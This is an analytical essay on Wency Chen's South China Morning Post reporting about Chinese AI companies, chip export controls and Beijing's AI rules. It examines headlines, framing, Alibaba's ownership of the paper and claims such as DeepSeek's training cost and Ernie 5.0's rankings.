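# Wency Chen's reporting on Chinese AI firms, chips and AI regulation

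## Who is Wency Chen, and how should the reporting be read?

Wency Chen is a technology reporter at the *South China Morning Post* (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Chen covers Chinese internet and artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including their models, their profits and losses, the chips they struggle to buy, and the regulators who supervise them. The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group that also develops AI models and designs chips. Much of Chen's reporting is therefore about the newspaper's owner or its competitors, which is worth keeping in mind, though the ownership doesn't necessarily determine what Chen writes.

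A few terms recur in this reporting. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) anyone can download and run. SCMP reporters usually call such models "open-source", though strictly speaking that term means more is released, such as the training code and data. Export controls, in this reporting, are US rules that ban the sale of certain technology to China or require a licence for it, mainly for advanced AI chips.

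The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on rules for generative AI. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the CAC's method as piecemeal. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the CAC and other authorities have issued separate measures for separate technologies, starting with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and later covering generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content and AI services with human-like personas. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees competition and consumer protection, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planning agency, can stop a foreign takeover.

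### Career

Chen came to technology from general reporting. According to KrASIA's author page, *Wency Chen*, Chen studied at Columbia Journalism School in New York and reported on art exhibits, the city's public schools, LGBTQ+ rights and Asian immigrants. Chen previously worked from Beijing for KrASIA, an English-language site about technology and business in Asia.

Chen's subjects at KrASIA were mixed. In late 2019 it ran Chen's short report that Huawei's phone shipments had grown 66 per cent in the third quarter, next to an item on free software from Baidu and Qihu 360 for spotting hidden cameras. Other pieces covered Tencent's news feed, the video site iQiyi and a start-up selling AI "talkbots" for customer service in Southeast Asia. About a year later, while Joe Biden was president-elect, KrASIA published two reports by Chen that were much closer to the later work. One was on the blocked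 US ban on TikTok and the unresolved deal with Oracle and Walmart, and the other was on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's record third-quarter sales of US$1.1 billion "amid tightening US export controls". Chen was therefore writing about export controls well before the chatbot boom drew general readers to the subject of AI chips.

Chen's byline appears in the SCMP by the first half of 2024 at the latest. The earliest example is Chen's *Shanghai AI start-up founded by ex-Microsoft engineers bets on 'scaling law'*, a report from Shanghai on StepFun, a developer of LLMs. The surviving copy is undated, but it describes a company founded in 2023 as a year old, and the SCMP's article numbering places it before a second StepFun report, *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says start-up founder* (Chen, 2024), which the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2024) reprinted on 9 July 2024. Chen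 may have joined the SCMP earlier, since the listings at the two publications leave a gap of more than three years between the TikTok report and the first StepFun one.

### The available articles

The South China Morning Post publishes feeds for its authors and for the people and companies it covers. Each entry gives the headline, byline, date and opening paragraphs. Five feeds carry reports by Chen. *Coco Feng* is named after a colleague, *Jiang Fan* and *Eddie Wu Yongming* after two Alibaba executives, *Liang Wenfeng* after the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, and *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology* after another AI developer. These feeds and the two StepFun articles include at least sixteen separate reports by Chen, nine written alone and seven with colleagues.

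| Subject | Chen alone | With colleagues | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and its competitors in retail and cloud | 6 | 4 | August 2025 to April 2026 |
| Other AI developers (StepFun, Baidu) | 3 | 0 | 2024 to January 2026 |
| Government decisions and US-China rivalry | 0 | 3 | April to May 2026 |

Two of the five feeds follow Alibaba executives and pick out Alibaba stories by design, so the first row doesn't measure Chen's interests. The gap between July 2024 and August 2025 exists because the feeds list recent items.

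The split between solo and shared work is more useful. Chen's solo articles in this set cover company news: a reorganisation of Alibaba's AI units, the launch of Baidu's Ernie 5.0 model and a new uniform for delivery riders. Chen shares the byline on the three articles about Chinese state decisions or the contest with Washington: with Ji Siqi and Coco Feng on a large fine in April 2026, with Feng and Vincent Chow on Beijing's order to undo Meta's purchase of the AI firm Manus, and with Chow on the two countries' diverging AI industries on 6 May 2026. A byline does not show who wrote or reported which part, and the order of the names is not a reliable guide, so any slant in those three reports can only be attributed to the team. Three articles are also too few to show that Chen never covers policy alone.

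A more serious limit is that the feed entries stop after two or three paragraphs, often in the middle of a sentence. A reader can see which fact comes first and, usually, whose account the report opens with, but can't conclude that the report lacks a critic, leaves out a caveat or fails to mention Alibaba's ownership, because newspapers routinely put these further down.

### Reports, columns and framing

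A news reporter tells readers what happened and attributes judgements to other people, while a columnist argues a case in their own voice. The SCMP keeps the two in separate sections. In March 2026, for example, it ran an opinion piece by Ke Meng about a forecast by Lin Junyang, until recently a technical leader on Alibaba's Qwen models. Lin had put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking a leading US AI firm within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, and Ke Meng wrote that most commentators had missed the more important question Lin raised. Chen's feed has fourteen entries, all in the paper's news and analysis sections, and none contains this kind of argument. When an executive in one of them predicts success, the prediction is the executive's and isn't evidence of what Chen believes.

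Reporters and editors still choose each report's subject, sources, order and wording. These choices, called framing, suggest what an event means. Readers can look for framing in the headline, the lead (the opening sentence or two), who is quoted and what is left out.

The first StepFun report is a good example, since Chen wrote it alone and it is longer than a feed entry. The only person Chen quotes is Zhu Yibo, StepFun's head of systems, who had briefed the press in Shanghai, so the company's claims fill much of the piece: a model with over 100 billion parameters, another in testing with more than a trillion, and a computing centre that the company expects to be among China's leading facilities. But Chen mentions the difficulty of getting advanced chips in the first sentence and explains it again in the body in the reporter's own voice. Asked about US export controls, Zhu called the challenges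 "manageable", and Chen added "without elaborating". With that phrase, Chen lets readers see how thin the answer was without disputing it, which is about as much scepticism as the conventions of a short news report allow.

Headlines should be read separately from the articles, because at most newspapers editors write them. On 29 August 2025 Ann Cao and Chen reported Alibaba's results for the June quarter. The headline described Alibaba as "confident of winning China's instant commerce war as quarterly profit surges 78%". Instant commerce means online shopping with very fast delivery, a market in which Alibaba was competing with the delivery company Meituan. Read quickly, the headline suggests that the delivery business was producing the profit. The second paragraph of the report, in the *Jiang Fan* feed, gives a different cause: the rise came mainly from changes in the value of Alibaba's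 investments and from selling assets. The article's web address, which probably preserves an earlier headline, mentions the investments and asset sales but not winning a war.

The next day's report, by Chen alone, opens with a judgement, attributed to company executives and analysts, that Alibaba had won "consumer mindshare". In November 2025 Chen and Cao reported that Meituan had slid to an operating loss of 19.8 billion yuan in its costly battle with Alibaba. Together, the two stories look flattering to Alibaba, which could suggest that the reporting favours the owner, though Meituan's loss was real and any business reporter would have led with it.

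In March 2026 Chen opened a report on Alibaba's next set of results with the company's target of US$100 billion in annual revenue from cloud and AI within five years, and ended the same sentence by noting that Alibaba had missed quarterly earnings estimates. The Baidu and StepFun reports also begin with the company's announcement. The pattern therefore more likely reflects the usual practice in company news of starting with the latest announcement than special treatment of one company. This reading is tentative because there are so few articles, and most are short extracts.

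### Alibaba's ownership of the paper

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) had powerful owners before Alibaba. Its corporate profile, *Our Company*, records that Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought the paper in 1986 and that the Malaysian businessman Robert Kuok's Kerry Group became its largest shareholder in 1993. Alibaba announced its agreement to buy the paper on 11 December 2015. It still owns the SCMP, as the paper's reporter Iris Deng noted on 8 April 2026 in an article about a new technology committee at Alibaba.

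The sale drew criticism at once. *R.I.P. SCMP?* (2015), published in ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, reported fears that the sale would increase mainland influence over Hong Kong and its tradition of a free press. According to ChinaFile, a letter to SCMP readers from Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman and now its chairman, made those fears worse.

In remarks quoted in a copy of the encyclopedia article *South China Morning Post*, Tsai replied that the fear of Alibaba compromising the paper's independence "reflects a bias of its own", because it assumes that only people with certain views are fit to own a newspaper. Tsai also argued that Western news organisations cover China through one lens, as a communist state, and that readers needed "a plurality of views". The publisher describes its coverage today as "intelligent, balanced and trustworthy".

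This exchange settles little about Chen's articles. The critics were predicting in 2015 what Alibaba would do with a newspaper it did not yet run, which is weak evidence about a report from 2026. Tsai's reply makes a fair point about double standards, but it addresses the owner's right to hold a view, while the critics were worried about the owner's power over editors. The reply also shows that the incoming owner had a public opinion about how journalists should cover China. That is a reason to look carefully at framing, but it is far from evidence that anybody told a reporter what to write. Better evidence would come from comparing the SCMP's coverage of Alibaba with its coverage of similar companies, or with other newspapers' coverage of the same events.

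Readers can check each article for a disclosure that Alibaba owns the paper. Chen's July 2024 report on StepFun includes one, although it mentions Alibaba only in passing, listing its Tongyi Qianwen among China's more than 200 AI models, so the paper evidently does not reserve the disclosure for stories about its owner. In the feeds, several colleagues, including Ann Cao and Hannah Wang in 2025 and Coco Feng in March 2026, disclose the ownership in their opening paragraphs. The openings of Chen's own Alibaba reports do not include the disclosure, but the extracts may well stop before it appears. In the StepFun report it comes in the fifth paragraph, further down than a feed entry normally reaches.

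### The platform fines of April 2026

One report involves all of these difficulties. On 17 April 2026 Ji Siqi, Coco Feng and Chen reported that SAMR, the market regulator, had fined seven e-commerce and food delivery platforms and their representatives a total of more than 3.6 billion yuan (about US$527 million). According to the regulator, the platforms had failed to check food vendors' licences properly and had knowingly let unverified "ghost" caterers trade. Alibaba's business was among those fined.

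The first two paragraphs, as they appear in the *Coco Feng* feed, name Pinduoduo, Meituan and JD.com as examples of the seven platforms. All three compete with Alibaba. The paragraphs mention neither Alibaba nor its ownership of the paper, so a suspicious reader who stopped there could conclude that the paper had shielded its owner.

The evidence does not support that conclusion. The reporters wrote that the seven "included" these three, so readers could tell there were others. The extract ends immediately afterwards, so we do not know whether the article later named Alibaba and disclosed the ownership. There could also be an innocent reason for the choice, such as the size of the individual fines. Because the report has three bylines and editors may have changed it, nobody can attribute the order of the companies to Chen.

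The reporters attribute the account of the offence to the regulator. The headline adds that the violations came "amid cutthroat rivalry", a phrase absent from the article's plainer web address. This links the food safety case to the price war between delivery platforms, which Chen had been covering since at least August 2025, and encourages readers to see the fine as a result of excessive competition as well as careless licensing checks.

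Four days later Feng, writing alone, returned to the case, describing a hidden office and violent resistance to the investigators. Feng called the fine a record and, in the second paragraph, listed the companies behind the seven platforms: PDD Holdings (which runs Pinduoduo), Meituan, JD.com, Alibaba and ByteDance. So even if the first report didn't name Alibaba further down, the SCMP told its readers within the week that the regulator had fined Alibaba, its owner.

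## How does Chen report on China's AI companies and their models?

Most of Chen's AI reporting is simpler than the story of the fines. A company releases a model or product, and Chen, alone or with colleagues, reports how big, cheap or popular it is. The numbers in these reports come from different sources and measure different things, and readers can't always tell where a number came from or what it measures. The most ambitious article of this kind is an early 2025 feature about DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models had just shaken the US stock market.

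### The DeepSeek feature

*How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*, by Jiang, Cao, Chen and Zhou Xin, opens with a donation of 138 million yuan (US$19 million) to Chinese charities in 2022. The donor used the name "an ordinary little pig", a nod to a short story by Wang Xiaobo, and was reportedly Liang Wenfeng, who then ran the hedge fund High-Flyer and later founded DeepSeek. High-Flyer used computer models to trade shares, which the article twice calls "quantum trading", evidently a slip for quantitative trading. The fund was under growing pressure from regulators, and on 28 January 2022 it publicly denied that its trading had caused a plunge in Chinese stocks.

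The reporters then jump three years. They write that DeepSeek, a spin-off from High-Flyer, really was responsible for a market fall, this time in the US. On 27 January 2025, technology shares lost almost US$1 trillion in value, including US$600 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. The reporters attribute the fall to DeepSeek's release of R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), a few weeks after V3, a more conventional large language model.

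This order makes the story an upset. An eccentric outsider who denied moving one stock market goes on to move a much bigger one, surprising investors who believed in the "high valuations of US chip and AI companies". Had the reporters started with how R1 works or with the export controls, the same facts would have read as a technical or policy story. The opening isn't simply patriotic, because Chinese regulators first appear in it as a source of trouble for Liang, which makes it harder to present DeepSeek as a triumph of state planning.

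The share prices are also weaker evidence than their place in the story suggests. The US$600 billion fall shows what investors feared on one Monday about future demand for Nvidia's chips. It doesn't measure R1's quality or what DeepSeek spent on it.

### "A fraction of the cost"

The central factual claim in the opening is that DeepSeek's two models rivalled OpenAI's "at a fraction of the cost". The reporters state this in their own voice. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, gives the company's own account of what V3 cost to train:

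| Stage of training | GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) | Cost at US$2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | US$5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | US$0.238 million |
| Later training to follow instructions | 5,000 | US$0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | US$5.576 million |

The chips were Nvidia H800s. The US$2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is an estimate of what the computing would cost on the open market, not of what DeepSeek paid.

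The figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours for V3 is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. To finish in the reported hours, each chip would have to perform around 340 trillion operations a second, about a third of an H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. An efficient team could manage this, particularly as DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

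The costs left out of the sum matter more. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. It counts only chip time, so it also excludes salaries. It covers V3 but not the further training that turned the V3 base model into R1, the model that set off the sell-off. OpenAI had published no comparable figure for its own models, so nobody outside the company could say how large the reporters' "fraction" was.

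"Cost" might instead mean the price customers pay, but a low price has several possible causes. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), in Fortune, lists cheaper electricity in China, companies' willingness to give up profit to win market share, and the efficiency that chip shortages forced on Chinese developers. Only the last is the kind of engineering feat the feature celebrates. The claim is probably right about the final training run and about prices, but the published evidence doesn't fully support it as a statement about what it takes to build such a model.

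DeepSeek has partly "upended" the industry's assumptions, as the headline has it. Chinese developers can still startle investors. In July 2026 Gordon suggested that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, had given markets their second such shock. But the belief that leading AI requires enormous spending has survived. Xinmei Shen reported in the South China Morning Post's *AI* feed on 30 April 2026 that the largest US tech companies were on track to spend more than US$700 billion on AI that year, far more than their Chinese counterparts. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing power. The V3 sum doesn't cover the chips needed every day to serve a popular model after the one-off expense of training it.

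Chen returned to DeepSeek on 24 April 2026, in a report with Vincent Chow on the release of V4. The wording is more careful this time. Chen and Chow add "which it said" to the claim that V4 was competitive with leading closed models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so readers can tell that the comparison is DeepSeek's. They give the size of the two versions (1.6 trillion parameters for V4-pro and 284 billion for V4-flash) and call the model open-source. The change in wording is weak evidence about Chen's own habits, because a breaking news story attributes more than a feature does and the two teams have only Chen in common. Four days later, Chow and Minxiao Chang wrote that V4 "did not make the same waves" as DeepSeek's breakthrough the year before.

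### Baidu's Ernie 5.0

Chen was the sole author of a South China Morning Post report on Baidu, the search engine company, on 22 January 2026. The report opens with the news that Baidu had unveiled Ernie 5.0, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that handles text, images, audio and video, and that its AI assistant had reached 200 million monthly active users. Outsiders can't easily check the parameter and user counts, but in the third paragraph Chen cites a ranking from outside the company, by LMArena, a website that compares models.

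The parameter count measures the model's size, not its ability. It is especially easy to misread for Ernie 5.0, a "mixture of experts" model divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given token. The Stack reported that less than 3 per cent of the parameters are active at any one time, or under 72 billion of the 2.4 trillion. The total gives some indication of how much memory the model needs, but the active share is a better guide to how much computing each answer takes. Readers also can't easily compare the total with those of American models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't disclosed the size of their recent ones.

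The 200 million figure counts users of the assistant, an app feature, rather than users of Ernie 5.0. Baidu previewed the model in November but only released it fully on the day of Chen's report, so most of those users must have come to the assistant while it ran on older models. A monthly active user normally needs to have used the service only once in the month. The figure is decent evidence that Baidu can put AI in front of a great many people, but it doesn't show how often they use it, whether they would pay for it, or whether they prefer it to a rival. Chen's sentence links the launch and the user count with the word "as", which is accurate about the timing but could lead readers to credit the new model with the audience.

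LMArena shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* reports that the model scored 1,460 points on 15 January 2026, ranking eighth in the world and first among Chinese models, with Zhipu's GLM-4.7 the next best Chinese model. Ernie came second in mathematics, behind one of OpenAI's models.

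This ranking is better evidence than the charts Baidu showed in November, because Baidu chose the tests in those charts but doesn't control the votes. VentureBeat reported that the charts showed a preview version matching or beating leading OpenAI and Google models at reasoning about images and understanding documents. The votes have limits too, since they measure which answer people like, and people can like a fluent answer that is wrong. The ranking also covers only one version, "Ernie-5.0-0110", at one point in time, and small differences near the top mean little. The Decoder put the model "on par" with OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1, while The Stack had it ahead.

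The lead in China was brief. By May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had joined the top Chinese language models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

Chen's clearest report on Qwen, the name of both Alibaba's family of models and its chatbot app, covers a partnership with China Eastern Airlines. On 23 April 2026, in an article with no co-author, Chen wrote that Alibaba had linked the app to the airline so that users could search for flights, buy tickets, choose seats and check in by chatting. The description of the service comes from Alibaba. Chen adds in the opening sentence that the deal pushes the app's ability to carry out tasks "beyond the company's own ecosystem and into real-world services".

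That was a fair description of one deal, but Alibaba's next big step took the opposite approach. On 10 May, Ben Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post, citing a source, that Alibaba was preparing to let Qwen users shop by chat on Taobao and Tmall, its shopping sites. Three days later, Ann Cao reported that Alibaba expected its AI models and applications to be bringing in 30 billion yuan (US$4.42 billion) a year by the end of 2026. Shen's *Alibaba unveils new Qwen model, custom chips* reported that the company also launched Qwen3.7-Max in May, along with new chips and cloud products.

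On 13 May Chen wrote a similar solo piece about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance's cloud unit had built ArkClaw, a service based on OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Chen wrote that the unit was "betting" that the next phase of AI would depend on cheaper tokens, more efficient computing and models that can take in longer texts. Chen tempered this by quoting ArkClaw's chief architect, Li Guodong, who said at an industry event that agents still accounted for only a single-digit percentage of token use, though the share was growing.

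There is little evidence that Chen treats Alibaba, the SCMP's owner, more kindly than its rivals. Chen describes what Alibaba's deal achieves and calls ByteDance's plan a bet, but Jiang used "betting" about Alibaba in the same week, so the SCMP doesn't keep the word for competitors. The news was also different, since Alibaba's airline booking service already works and the ByteDance story was about a plan to make money. The report on Baidu, another Alibaba rival, is if anything the most flattering of the three, with two big numbers and a rise up the rankings in its first three paragraphs.

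The opening of the Qwen report doesn't mention that Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, but the disclosure may come further down, as it did in Chen's StepFun report. The newspaper is open about the connection elsewhere, and the description at the top of its *Qwen* topic page names Alibaba as the paper's owner.

The SCMP feeds described here include no report by Chen mainly about the models of Tencent (which makes Hunyuan), Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax, though Chen may well have written some.

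### Recurring subjects and the place of safety

| Report | Byline | What the opening stresses | Whose claim it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek feature, early 2025 | Four reporters | Market shock, low cost, parity with OpenAI | The reporters' own voice |
| Ernie 5.0, January 2026 | Chen | Size, users, ranking | Baidu and LMArena |
| Qwen and China Eastern, April 2026 | Chen | A new use for the app | Alibaba |
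| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Chow and Chen | Parity with US models, size, open release | DeepSeek |
| ArkClaw, May 2026 | Chen | Cheaper tokens, profit | ByteDance |

Chen writes most often about cost and comparisons with competitors. Chen also covers rankings outside chatbots, reporting on 11 May 2026 that China had come third, behind the US and UK, in an index of AI for medicine and biotechnology. Chen noted that the index's publisher, Deep Knowledge Group, works in investment as well as research, which is useful to know because the group may have an interest in the field. Only the Baidu report leads with user numbers. Chen hardly mentions funding, apart from High-Flyer's role in DeepSeek's origins.

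Chen's reporting gives uneven attention to whether a model's weights are open. Chow and Chen call V4 open-source in their first sentence, but Chen's opening on Ernie 5.0 doesn't mention that Baidu kept that model closed. The distinction has become more important since DeepSeek's breakthrough. In April 2026, Chow reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Alibaba and Zhipu had held back the weights of some of their newest models to earn more from them. A reader who knows Chinese AI mainly from the DeepSeek stories could easily assume that Chinese models are usually open.

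None of the five openings mentions model safety, including how a company tested its model before release, what the model refuses to do, or how somebody might misuse it. The closest example in Chen's bylined work is a report with Chow and Enoch Yiu on 5 March 2026, which opens with Beijing's emphasis on the "safe and orderly development" of AI in its five-year plan. That opening is about safety as a state goal, not the behaviour of any particular model.

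In March 2026 Chow reported that Tencent was adding OpenClaw agents to WeChat, China's most popular app, and noted in the first sentence that the authorities were still warning about the risks, whereas Chen's report on ByteDance's version of the tool opens with the business case. This difference is probably due in part to how the newsroom divides its work. The SCMP describes Chow's beat as how society copes with increasingly powerful AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports Chow's reporting. In April Chow also covered new rules requiring Chinese companies to set up AI ethics committees, and Chinese worries about AI-powered cyberattacks. Someone who read only Chen's articles would therefore see much less about AI risk than someone who read the whole paper.

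## How does Chen report on US chip controls and Beijing's AI rules?

Chen usually covers government policy by showing how it affects a company, such as when the company can't buy a chip or has to undo a sale. This makes the practical effects easy to follow but leaves less room to explain what Washington or Beijing was trying to achieve.

The earliest known example is the late-2020 KrASIA report on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The summary mentions the record sales and a breakthrough in "N+1", SMIC's name for the manufacturing process after its 14-nanometre generation. SMIC had to develop N+1 without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that other leading chipmakers use for their finest patterns, because the Netherlands, under US pressure, had not let their maker, ASML, export them to China. SMIC later used the next version of the process to make AI chips for Huawei.

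The headline doesn't make clear whether SMIC was overcoming the US export controls or had not yet been affected by them. The second is more likely, because Washington had not told SMIC's American suppliers until that September that they might need licences, and Huawei had been stocking up on chips before a separate US ban took effect the same month. SMIC's revenue fell to US$981 million in the next quarter.

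### Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In *Trump’s new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei’s secretive Ascend AI chips*, Chen reported from Shanghai that, under the guidance, using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The department had also scrapped the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy.

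Chen's first six paragraphs report the prohibition on using Huawei's Ascend chips without explaining how this could break American law, so a reader could easily take it for a simple ban on a competitor's product. The Commerce Department argued that Huawei had probably relied on US software or equipment without the licence it needed. US rules forbid knowingly using a product made in breach of the controls, so even a data centre in a third country could violate them by running Ascend chips.

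Beijing quickly warned that the guidance could undermine a truce in the trade war, Lim (2025) reported in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*. The Commerce Department soon removed "anywhere in the world" from its press release but kept the guidance. Chen's opening has the original wording, presumably because the report predates the change.

The only person Chen quotes by name in these paragraphs is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, who called Huawei "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world" and said China was "not behind" in AI. Huang had a commercial reason to praise Huawei, because Nvidia was losing sales to the controls and a strong Huawei helped the case for letting Nvidia compete with it in China.

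Chen also writes, without citing anyone, that Huawei can produce chips that "rival Nvidia's in performance". This is in tension with the previous paragraph, where Chen explains that Huawei discloses so little that the only public information comes from outsiders who take the chips apart.

The claim could be true of Nvidia's H20 but not of its best chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within US limits, and its arithmetic speed is only about 15 per cent of that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei could beat the H20 on that measure, though the H20 moves data in and out of memory quickly, which matters a great deal when a chatbot is writing an answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in 2026 that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of an H100. It expects Huawei's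 chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

The difference in production is larger still. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A developer can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. On Epoch AI's figures, it would need about two Ascend 950s for every H100, not counting the extra electricity and the computing power lost in linking them. But it has to be able to get the chips, and the main bottleneck in supply is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

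US controls therefore limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make, while also sending it customers who can't buy from Nvidia. Chen's opening covers only the second effect, presenting Huawei as the company that can cut China's dependence on imports. The 2024 StepFun report put more emphasis on the obstacle, starting with how hard it was for Chinese developers to get advanced chips. Chen has thus presented the controls as an obstacle in one article and a spur to self-sufficiency in another, but neither opening indicates how far Chinese chips could make up for the restricted imports.

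### Did companies have to "pick a side"?

Analysts whom Chen doesn't name in the opening said Washington's guidance was "essentially forcing global tech firms to pick a side" between Chinese and American hardware. The claim was partly a prediction, and the next eighteen months were a reasonable test of it. None of Chen's known articles cover Nvidia's sales of the H20 or the later H200 to China, so the following account relies on other reporters.

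Given the choice, Chinese companies would mostly have kept buying from Nvidia. Joyce ZK Lim (2025), in *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*, explained that Nvidia had better hardware, software and networking, and that buying from Huawei meant depending on a competitor. The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had stated an "expectation" of the money but hadn't published a regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025).

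In December 2025 President Trump went further and let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The administration relaxed the licensing rules the next month, according to *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026). The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, which is also faster, so Epoch AI estimated that it was far better than anything Huawei could offer.

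By then Beijing was also holding up imports of Nvidia chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 of the company's advanced chips were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland. If they were all H200s, Huawei would need to make about 1.2 million Ascend 950s to replace their computing power. China's government was evidently willing to accept a serious shortage, at least for a time, to protect its own chip industry or improve its bargaining position.

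Washington tightened its rules again the same month. *Bessent vs Lutnick* describes licence requirements, introduced on 16 November, for selling advanced chips to buyers in named third countries that officials suspect of passing them to China. Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting remote access to overseas data centres. A US rule in force since 19 November, which the law firm Morrison Foerster has analysed, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, reported that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, and that China was pushing harder for self-reliance.

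Chen's analysts were right that the choice of hardware would become political, but they were less accurate, at least in the part Chen reports first, about who would force that choice. In May 2025 Washington seemed to be forcing it, but by November 2026 a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia chips needed consent from both Washington and Beijing.

On 18 March 2026, Xinyi Wu, Chen and Coco Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that the cloud units of Alibaba and Baidu were raising some prices by as much as 34 per cent. From 18 April, Alibaba would charge between 5 and 34 per cent more for services running on its own AI chips, such as the Zhengwu 810E. The reporters link the increases to demand for AI and the cost of infrastructure, and compare them with earlier increases by American cloud companies. The report's opening doesn't mention export controls, though a shortage of Nvidia chips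 presumably makes it easier for Alibaba to charge more for its own. The report also shows that Huawei is not China's only alternative to Nvidia, since Alibaba could hardly raise prices like this if nobody wanted its chips.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

In Chen's AI reporting, Beijing's most forceful intervention is its decision to block Meta's US$2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus is registered in Singapore but developed its products in mainland China. The NDRC, the planning agency, announced the decision on 27 April 2026 and asked the parties to cancel the deal. Feng and Vincent Chow reported the order that day in the South China Morning Post, and Chen joined them for an analysis on 28 April.

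The first report calls the deal a "proposed purchase", while the analysis describes an acquisition for Meta to "unwind". Feng, Chen and Chow open with analysts who expected the process to be "time-consuming", "complex" and "difficult" because the deal had already gone so far. Meta had announced it roughly four months earlier, and Manus had since given Meta's employees accounts with unlimited use of its product, among other things.

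Manus can close the accounts in an afternoon, but they show that the two companies had started working together, which makes the deal harder to undo. Meta can hand back shares, and the sellers can return the money if they still have it. It is much harder to take back what Meta's engineers have learned about how Manus's agents work, or to make employees return to a company they thought they had left. A regulator that stops a deal before it closes avoids most of these problems.

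The headline is about how Beijing will "exert its authority", but neither company is an easy target. Meta is American, and China already blocks its social networks. Manus is registered in Singapore, so the NDRC can't simply transfer its shares. But Beijing can apply pressure in other ways. Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, and people who built Manus in mainland China may still have family, property or business there.

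The headline presupposes Beijing's right to intervene and leaves open only how it could do so. But readers first learn that the order may be hard to enforce, and no official would choose to begin there. The reporters also rely on analysts in the opening, though they could have led with the NDRC's statement.

Five weeks earlier, Feng and Chen had covered another foreign purchase, also in the South China Morning Post. ByteDance had agreed to sell Moonton, a games studio, to a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund for more than US$6 billion, about three times the price of Manus. The article opens as ordinary business news, drawn partly from an internal memo the paper had seen, and doesn't mention a regulator. The contrast with Manus is probably partly because Beijing minded losing AI technology more than it minded foreign ownership. But the buyers also came from different countries,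 and Beijing's relations with Washington were much worse than its relations with Riyadh.

### The rules for generative AI

None of Chen's known articles is mainly about the CAC's rules for generative AI or China's proposals for global AI governance, though Chen may have written some. The CAC's rules apply to many of the products in Chen's company news.

The CAC's interim measures took effect in August 2023. They cover generative AI services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and companies' internal use. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, take steps against discrimination and uphold "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. For large public chatbots, this has become a registration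 system with tests before launch.

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 indicates what the tests involve. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those the testers select. Because a model could pass by refusing everything, developers must also prepare at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions selected from this second list. Much of this is censorship, but it also limits what companies can release, and readers of a story about a new model's size and price wouldn't know about those limits.

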